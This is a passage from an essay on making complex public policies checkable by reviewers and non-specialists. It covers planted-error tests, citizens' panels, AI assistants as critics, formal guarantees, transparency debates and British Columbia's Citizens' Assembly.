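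The overlap between independent reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed, without planting any. If one reviewer finds 10 errors, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the draft contains about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 errors. The two reviewers have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher.

An institution can also pay an outsider to look for reasons to reject the proposal, since staff may hesitate to embarrass their colleagues. The failed bonus in the emissions study suggests choosing people who are already knowledgeable and sceptical instead of relying on money to make them so. Payment for each confirmed error should depend on how serious it is, or the institution will mostly be paying for reports of typing mistakes. Sceptics also raise more false alarms, so someone else should judge whether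 the errors they report are real.

Citizens' panels can find different errors. A panel is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who question expert witnesses over several days and then report on the proposal. They are unlikely to find a mistake in a regression, but may well notice that the designers of a timetable ignored childcare, as happened in Boston. The main danger is that panels depend on their witnesses. If everyone who testifies helped to build the proposal, the panel will hear only the objections that the proposal's designers thought of. The panel should be able to call critics, and an independent expert should help it find them.

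Panels also discuss what they hear, which can correct misunderstandings. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the judgements they felt strongly confident about raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. But these reviewers were specialists, and a group can also agree on a mistake. An office can test a panel by planting errors in its briefing papers, as long as it tells members beforehand that it may do so and reveals the errors before they write their report.

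### AI assistants that criticise or debate a draft

AI systems are already useful for finding specific defects. In Litvak's test, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst of the 11 systems caught 30. All 11 together caught 93, because they missed different errors. Newer models have appeared since he ran the tests in March and June 2026, so the individual scores matter less than the gain from combining systems.

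Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each, and some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have been right. Somebody has to read them all, and a tired reviewer may dismiss a good one. An office should record how much time its staff spend on false alarms, as well as how many errors the assistant finds.

Models are much weaker at judging whether a proposal is worthwhile. Baig and colleagues asked them to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Almost all the models scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that addressed different questions, but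 a reviewer more often has to choose between answers to the same question.

The test has limits. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable had little chance to think and couldn't search the web. Agreeing with experts also doesn't guarantee being right. To get closer to results, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments, then attempted every one. The models' first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written first. Other models judged the experiments' value, so this standard isn't fully independent either.

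Research proposals differ from regulations, but both require judging what matters and what will work. For now, an office should use AI assistants to find contradictions, unsupported claims and missing cases, but not to rank the options.

The office can have one assistant argue for the proposal and another against it, instead of asking for a verdict. This guarantees that the reviewer hears some objections, but one argument may win because of its style. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge an AI system's output and found that it is difficult to give useful help to people who know the system is usually right.

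The office can reduce this risk by requiring both assistants to support each claim with something the reviewer can check, such as a clause, a row of data or a test case. An assistant that claims "the taper harms low earners" would have to name an income at which someone loses money. The reviewer should then run that case without the assistant's help.

### When the assistant and the author miss the same things

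An assistant adds little if it misses the same errors as the human reviewer. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and an assistant finds 14. If their misses are unrelated, together they should find about 17 or 18. If the assistant's 14 include all of the reviewer's 12, together they find only 14. Their individual scores are the same in both cases, so the office should also record which errors each one found.

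The danger is greater when the same model, or a similar one, wrote the proposal, because the errors left in the draft are the ones it failed to detect while writing. A model that left out the needs of shift workers when it drafted a timetable may well miss the same omission when it reviews one. People could then mistake its approval for an independent check.

Switching to another developer's model only partly helps. In the simulated surveys, when the best model made a large error, the second best was usually wrong in the same direction. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. One paper was missing its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged this. People also struggle with omissions, according to *For the record*, so adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem.

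A reviewer that confidently confirms an error does more harm than one that only misses it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) asked a language model to check a table of facts from research papers after the researchers had planted errors in it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted every entry in the swapped rows and columns, and cited page numbers to support them. Models have improved since then, but those page numbers would have given a human reviewer the same reason to defer to the model as the citations gave the doctors.

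To find omissions, reviewers need a list of what the draft should contain, and they should write it before anyone opens the draft. For the council's grant, the list might include a definition of income, a duty to check income, a right of appeal, a start date and a test against every other benefit. The assistant can compare the draft with the list, and should have the original data and comments as well as the finished text. People from the affected groups should help write the list, because they know about problems that may not appear in any document the model has seen.

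The same caution applies to the planted errors. Litvak built his benchmark with help from Claude, and versions of Claude were among the systems he tested. If a model generates all the errors, the test covers only the kinds of mistake that model can generate. An office should take some of its planted errors from mistakes that people found in earlier rules after adoption, because those got past a real review.

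## How far complex policies can be made checkable by non-specialists

An office can measure how much its reviewers miss and improve their work, but even good reviewers would fail with some policies. A policy may cover too many cases to review, or the reasons for it may take years of training to follow. Publishing the rule may help people cheat, and checking it may cost more than it is worth. These obstacles have different remedies, so a reviewer should find out which obstacle applies before concluding that ordinary people can't check a policy.

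### Policies with too many cases

Suppose a council plans a monthly hardship payment. Each month an official answers six yes-or-no questions about a resident, such as whether she is ill, in work or behind with her rent. There are 2^6 = 64 possible sets of answers. If December's payment can depend on every answer since January, the number of possible histories is

64^12 = 2^72 ≈ 5 × 10^21.

A computer that tried a billion histories a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all.

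Now suppose the payment depends only on this month's answers and on a balance of hardship credits, from 0 to 9, which the resident builds up and spends. That leaves 64 × 10 = 640 cases. At a minute each, a resident could read them all in under eleven hours. Many cases will also have the same result and can be combined. For example, if nobody with an empty balance gets a payment, one row can replace 64.

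The balance replaces the resident's history, much as the distilled common-pool rule used only the last round. Two residents with four credits therefore get the same treatment even if one has been ill for ten months and the other for one. If the council thinks this matters, it can add a count of consecutive months of illness (none, one, two, or three or more), which raises the number of cases to at most 2,560. The council can then see how many more cases each extra piece of history adds to check, and residents can argue about whether it is worth adding. If a neural network calculates the payment from the whole year's record, nobody has chosen which parts of the past should count.

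Size is mainly a problem for rules that must cover many future situations. A program that draws up a school timetable may search an enormous number of options, but parents only have to read the one it proposes.

### Guarantees that hold at every step

Some questions cover the whole year instead of a single month. For example, a resident may want to know whether her balance can ever fall below zero and leave her owing the council. The reviewer can answer this without going through every history by checking that everyone starts with a balance from 0 to 9, and that in each of the 640 cases the rule keeps the next month's balance in that range. If both are true, the balance stays in range in February, then in March, and so on for as long as the policy runs. Mathematicians call this reasoning induction. A promise that compares one month's payment with the next takes more work to check, because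 each of the 640 cases can lead to 64 sets of answers, but a computer can check all 40,960 pairs almost instantly.

If a policy doesn't do what was promised, the computer can print a case that shows the failure. A resident can then work through that case by hand without understanding how the program found it.

A guarantee has to address what people are worried about. Suppose the council guarantees that no payment will fall by more than 50 from one month to the next. A resident who gets 600 in January could lose 50 every month and be down to 50 in December without the council breaking its guarantee. A minimum payment for anyone who is ill would prevent this. Residents are better placed than specialists to say which guarantees they need, and specialists can then check whether those guarantees hold.

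### Checking a policy in parts

The council could also split the policy in two. Three of the questions would determine help with rent and the other three would determine help with care, each with its own balance. A reviewer could then check 8 × 10 = 80 cases for each part, or 160 in all, instead of 6,400 combinations of answers and balances. A housing adviser could check the rent part and a carers' group the care part.

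This works only if neither part affects the other. Suppose the council makes both parts draw on the same balance to save on administration, and each part may spend up to the full balance. If a resident with three credits qualifies for both kinds of help in the same month, each part spends three and her balance falls to −3. Each part passed its own test, as the grant and the rent supplement did before anyone combined their tapers.

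The council can prevent this by processing rent first and letting the care part spend only what remains, or by limiting each part to half of the balance, rounded down. Under the second option, neither part can cause an overdraft whatever the other does, so reviewers can still check them separately.

Before dividing a policy into parts, reviewers should list everything the parts share, including people's time. One part might require a resident to attend a job interview, and another might require her to be at home for a care assessment. Each requirement is reasonable on its own, but she can't meet both if the appointments are at the same time.

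### Nguyen's argument against explaining everything to the public

Dividing a policy into small parts doesn't help if people lack the training to judge any of them. The philosopher Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that demanding explanations in such cases can do harm. His argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts can't grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
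3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

Nguyen builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned in 2002 that transparency leads experts to make up reasons to give the public. He considers this the mildest effect. Under closer supervision, experts limit themselves to actions they can defend in public, and in the worst case they start to pursue the public measure itself. For example, members of the US Congress accused the National Endowment for the Arts of misusing its funds, citing poor box-office returns for the plays it supported. An arts official could respond by choosing the best plays among those that will sell a reasonable number of tickets, or by simply choosing the plays that will sell the most.

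Nguyen cites evidence that the worst case happens. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its success would look like failure. When a magazine began ranking US law schools, administrators at first weighed the rankings against other goals, but within a decade most had made the rankings their main goal.

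Each step can be challenged when the subject is a proposed rule. The demand in step 1 is narrower than it sounds, because people who must live under a rule can ask what it does, who loses and what it is for without asking a statistician to defend every detail of a regression. Nguyen is writing about expert fields such as medicine and the arts, and he accepts that transparency is usually appropriate for political leaders.

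Step 2 is convincing for human experts. Nguyen's example is a paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill but can't fully explain how. A neural network can't state its reasons either, but the doctor has a record of patients, and other doctors share her training and can judge her work. A newly trained AI tax planner has no record outside a simulation, and nobody understands why it proposes the policies it does, so the public can't rely on expert understanding in place of its own.

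The pressure in step 3 depends on the audience, which suggests having specialist regulators check the experts. Nguyen replies that the public would still have to decide whether to trust the regulators, who may hope to work for the firms they regulate. He is more hopeful about an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, in which trust passes along a chain of neighbouring fields, starting with something anyone can see. People can see that bridges stay up, so they trust engineers, who can judge materials scientists, who can judge physicists.

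As for step 4, Nguyen objects to judging experts by their results alone, because non-experts often choose the wrong results to look at. The website Charity Navigator, for example, long gave charities higher ratings for spending less on overhead. This seemed sensible to donors but pushed charities to employ too few people to do the work well. The objection is weaker where affected people know the result best. For example, a person who received a Robodebt notice could tell without an expert's help that she had earned nothing in a fortnight it covered.

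Some distortion is also desirable. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. They had no evidence for some of their fears about telling patients. Having to defend that practice in public would have rightly restricted their judgement. Nguyen similarly concedes that doctors aren't experts on what a patient values, and that developers of software that predicts reoffending aren't experts on fairness, so he thinks public scrutiny of such developers is particularly justified.

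Nguyen fears that experts will end up pursuing only what they can state in simple public terms. Search programs have this limit from the start, though he doesn't discuss it, because they can optimise only the objective that someone wrote down. Experienced staff may see that a map is bad for a reason that no formula includes, as when a San Francisco official removed school zones that looked impractical. The district would lose that judgement if it accepted only numerical reasons for removing a map, but it needs some reason to be able to detect favouritism. A sensible compromise is for staff to give a short reason in ordinary words, which a planner from another district reviews.

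Affected people can also have reasons that outsiders find hard to appreciate. Nguyen describes a university support programme for LGBTQ+ students that wanted spaces reserved for those students. Administrators understood the request but gave it much less weight than the staff did, who had lived with harassment. A form that accepts only measurable losses would exclude objections like this, so an institution should let people describe a harm in their own terms.

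### When publishing a rule helps people cheat

A public body may refuse to publish a rule because people would exploit it, and this concern can be valid. For example, if an office is known to inspect only claims above 5,000, dishonest people will claim 4,999.

The case for keeping a rule secret to prevent gaming is strongest when people can change what the rule measures without changing what the measure stands for, for example by splitting one large claim into two small ones. If a landlord reads the safety standard and repairs the boiler in order to pass, publication has worked. If people can't change what the rule measures, publication gives them nothing to exploit. New York's education department, for example, withheld lottery numbers from families, even though families couldn't change numbers the city had already drawn.

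Random checks may work better than a secret threshold. Suppose a false claim gains someone 1,000 and the office examines one claim in ten, chosen by lot. Any penalty above 10,000 makes cheating a loss on average, even if everyone knows the rule and the odds. Such a penalty would be harsh on anyone who made an honest mistake and couldn't prove it. If the office checks one claim in four instead, a penalty just above 4,000 is enough.

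A body that still needs secrecy should keep secret only its methods for detecting cheating. It is unfair to expect people to follow a duty, or claim a benefit, under conditions they aren't allowed to read. An independent reviewer should see the secret part, and the body should set a date for publishing it. The body can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it now, so that people can later check that the text wasn't changed.

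Fear of cheating is probably an excuse for keeping a rule secret if officials can't describe the cheating, or if consultants already sell advice on how the rule works. In the second case, secrecy hides the rule only from people who can't afford the advice. Publishing a rule also exposes its loopholes, such as the one in the common-pool formula, to people who want to close them.

### What checking costs

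The three-year revision of one number in the US standard for fine particles shows how much work checking can take. The revision drew 700,000 comments, and reading each for one minute would have taken one person nearly six working years. Caputo calls the resulting delay, expense, defensive paperwork and distance from the public a "scrutability tax" on governments.

Caputo traces the problem to how courts handle subjects they can't master. In the deliberations over *Chevron*, a case that involved emissions modelling, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges who couldn't assess the science could still ask whether the agency had kept a record and given reasons. He argues that each of these requirements made particular decisions easier to review, but that together they made the whole system harder to understand.

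The procedure in this example may still have been worthwhile, since an air quality standard affects the whole country and a single number can require a great deal of evidence. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) cites a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 programme offices, almost all of which reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. But a long procedure can also exclude the people it is supposed to protect. Broughel describes how well-funded parties overwhelm agencies with technical material, which makes it more expensive for everyone else to take part.

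An institution can compare the cost of a further check with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a review costs 50,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a flaw that would cost residents 400,000. It prevents 80,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. If a second review at the same price has only a one in twenty chance of finding another such flaw, it prevents 20,000 on average, and the money is better spent elsewhere. These probabilities are guesses unless the institution has measured how often its reviewers find flaws. The calculation shouldn't be the only consideration when someone could lose their home because of a flaw.

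### British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly

Since nobody can check everything, people must rely on others who have checked. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, argue that this reliance can be a sound judgement rather than a failure to think. Trusting someone with a task makes sense if they are competent at it and their interests match one's own. Such trust also frees time to watch those who deserve less of it.

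In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia tested whether non-specialists could assess a complex policy when its government asked a group of residents, the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, to examine the voting system. Organisers chose one woman and one man from each electoral district by a nearly random process and excluded politicians and party professionals. Warren and Gastil say the assembly had 170 members, but Pilon (2010), in *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, gives 160, which fits better with the province's 79 districts. The members spent ten months attending lectures, holding public hearings and debating. More than 90% of them then backed a switch to the single transferable vote.

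Under the single transferable vote, voters rank the candidates in a district that elects several members. Ranking candidates is easy, but few people could check the count. Suppose 100 people vote for three seats. In a common version, a candidate needs 26 votes, the smallest number that no more than three candidates can reach. If Ann gets 40 first choices, she has 14 more than she needs, so each of her 40 ballots passes to the voter's next choice at 14/40, or 0.35, of a vote. If no remaining candidate has 26 votes, the one with the fewest drops out, and those ballots also pass to the voters' next choices.

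The province voted on the proposal in May 2005. It got 57.7% of the vote, just short of the 60% the government required. Yet Pilon reports that in a poll published three days before the referendum, 66% of respondents said they knew "nothing" or "very little" about the system.

Warren and Gastil summarise survey findings on how voters decided, from Cutler, Johnston and colleagues' *Deliberation, information, and trust* (2009). About three-fifths of voters, whom the researchers called "distrustful populists", wanted to know whether the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform consisted of people like themselves who had the public interest in mind. A more educated group also asked whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. The ballot question, as given in the assembly's final report, drew attention to the assembly by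 describing the electoral system "as recommended by" it.

The same proposal got only 39% in a second vote in 2009. Warren and Gastil think the assembly had faded from memory and could no longer guide voters. Pilon agrees that its influence had weakened but puts more weight on party politics. In 1996 a party had won the province with fewer votes than its main rival, and in 2001 the winner took 77 of 79 seats with 57% of the vote, so supporters of both main parties had reason to want a different system in 2005. The 2005 election seemed to restore normal competition, and support for reform among the governing party's voters then collapsed. The government had also changed "recommended" to "proposed" in the ballot question and paid for campaigns on both sides.

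Surveys found that voters knew hardly more about the system in 2009 than in 2005, so Pilon makes a good case that they didn't reject it because they had come to understand it. But so many things changed between the votes that the fall in support can't show how much the assembly had contributed. The link that surveys found between knowing about the assembly and voting yes is better evidence, though people who learn about an assembly may already be more open to reform.

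In Oregon, a panel of 24 voters spent five days studying a 2010 proposal for mandatory minimum prison sentences, which had close to 70% support. The panel opposed it by 21 to 3 and wrote a one-page statement for the official voters' guide. In an online survey experiment, two-thirds of people who saw no information or only the official description supported the proposal, compared with 40% of those who read the panel's statement. The statement included arguments and findings as well as the panel's vote, so some readers may have changed their minds because of the arguments rather than because they trusted the panel.

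### What makes this trust well placed

If three-fifths of voters in the British Columbia survey asked only whether the assembly's members were people like them, they might also have supported an assembly of similar people who had learned nothing. The members did learn a great deal, but much of the electorate wasn't checking whether they had. An institution that asks people to trust a panel must therefore make sure the panel is competent, rather than rely on the public to notice if it isn't.

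| What people should be able to find out | British Columbia's assembly | Reviewers of an algorithmic proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the checkers gain from approving it | Nearly random selection, without politicians | No payment from the supplier and no role in the design |
| Whether they had the chance to understand it | Ten months of lectures, hearings and debate | Enough time with the file, the designers and critics |
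| Whether they really checked it | Open proceedings and published materials | A list of the cases they ran and the errors they found |
| Whether they disagreed | More than 90% in favour | A published vote and the minority's reasons |

Planted errors can give the public the kind of visible starting point that Kitcher's chain requires. Few residents could judge a review of a tax simulation, but anyone can understand that the reviewers found 18 of the 20 well-hidden errors planted to test them.

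Trust should also be limited to the version the panel checked. Saving money on the process can undermine trust too. In 2014 Oregon cut its panels to 20 people and three and a half days, and they no longer heard from neutral witnesses, so voters had less reason to trust them than the 2010 panel.

These conditions won't satisfy everyone. Holst and Molander discuss the philosopher David Estlund's objection to expert authority, which is that people will unavoidably disagree about who the experts are. Selecting a panel by lot avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to agree on who is wisest. But the panel still needs teachers and witnesses, and someone has to choose them. Publishing the list of names and letting critics add to it would leave fewer grounds for suspicion.

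### Whether AI changes the limits

Caputo thinks AI can make government much less work to understand. Earlier technologies, such as punch cards and computers, produced more records, but scarce human experts still had to read them. A language model can translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion and answer questions about a huge file. Agencies could use it to process comments, and courts, legislators and the public could use it to examine what the agencies decided. Caputo also expects auditing to take less work per decision, since one audit of a system can support many decisions.

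Broughel doubts that a lack of understanding is the main problem, arguing that officials' incentives matter more and that AI does not change them. An agency that has already decided can use AI to produce a better-looking justification, and the reasoning it publishes may not be the reasoning it used. In a note introducing Broughel's essay, Caputo calls this danger "scrutability theater".

Broughel also fears that AI will make comments less informative. Writing a detailed comment used to take a lot of work, so it indicated that the sender had something at stake and something to say. If polished comments take almost no effort, agencies may discount all of them, and people with real knowledge may stop writing. Fake comments were a problem even before language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation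 were fake.

In the same note, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives, that more capable government may not be more accountable, and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI might help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly. Officials have more reason to write an honest file if they expect outsiders to examine all of it.

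Both arguments are plausible, and which one applies depends largely on what the AI system produces. Suppose an outsider uses a model to search the hardship policy and finds a resident whose balance falls below zero. Anyone can confirm this by hand, so it doesn't matter who built the model or what its owner wanted. But if a council publishes a fluent summary of why its policy is fair, residents can't tell from the summary what it leaves out. Citations may only make the summary more persuasive, as they seemed to for the doctors who answered questions about skin conditions.

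An institution that wants outsiders to benefit from AI should publish the rule as a program that anyone can run, along with its test cases and data that don't identify people. Outsiders can then use their own models to look for faults. They can judge whether the openness is only for show by checking what the institution did about the faults they reported. If it receives dozens of confirmed errors and never changes a draft, better explanations haven't made it more accountable.

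AI also affects the other obstacles unevenly. It can search a long rule for loopholes, which helps drafters close them before adoption but also helps people exploit them afterwards. It can't reduce the number of possible histories, though it may help designers find a version of the policy that depends on fewer facts. It also can't decide for residents which guarantees they need most.

### What to do with a policy that nobody can check

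An institution that can neither check a policy nor find someone trustworthy who has checked it still has several options.

| Response | When it fits | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the policy | The complexity adds little | Possibly some performance | The simple rule treats different people alike |
| Limit its scope | Mistakes would be small and easy to reverse | Fewer people benefit | Officials widen the limits without a new review |
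| Make it expire | Problems would show up within the period | People can't plan far ahead | Officials renew it without looking at the results |
| Refuse it | Mistakes would be severe or permanent | The present rule stays, with its faults | People reject a good policy because it is unfamiliar |

Simplifying should usually come first, because it is the only option that removes the problem. Designers can drop one input at a time and measure how much worse the results get. If the hardship policy does almost as well with only the current month and a balance, the council has no good reason to use the whole year's record.

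Limiting the scope can mean restricting what the system may do instead of how many people it covers. If the council wants to keep a learned planner that nobody can explain, it could publish a simple formula and require every payment to be within 10% of the formula's result. If the formula gives 500, the planner can pay anything from 450 to 550. A resident may never learn why she got 470, but she can check that it is within the limits, and she knows she can't get more than 50 a month less than the formula gives. The planner could still pay one group 10% less than the formula every month, so the council should also limit the average difference from the formula for each group. An auditor with all the records can check this.

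An expiry date is useful if faults are likely to appear before the policy expires. The old rule should return automatically unless the council votes to renew the policy, because otherwise doing nothing would keep it in force. As with a pilot, the council should state in advance what results would justify renewal and who will measure them. Expiry suits a bus timetable much better than a pension, because people plan for retirement decades ahead and a fault may take as long to appear.

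Rejecting a policy because people can't check it also harms people if the present rule is bad. Most people can't check existing law either, and few taxpayers could follow the whole tax code. But existing law has a text, and courts and advisers have had years to find its faults. A new policy that nobody can read has neither advantage. Its supporters should have to show a large benefit to real people, and the institution should first try a simpler version or narrower limits, or run a short trial.

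If a policy could take away someone's home or main income, and no independent person can say when it would do so, the institution should reject it even if a simulation shows a gain for the average resident. The designers can resubmit it once they have a version that passes this check.
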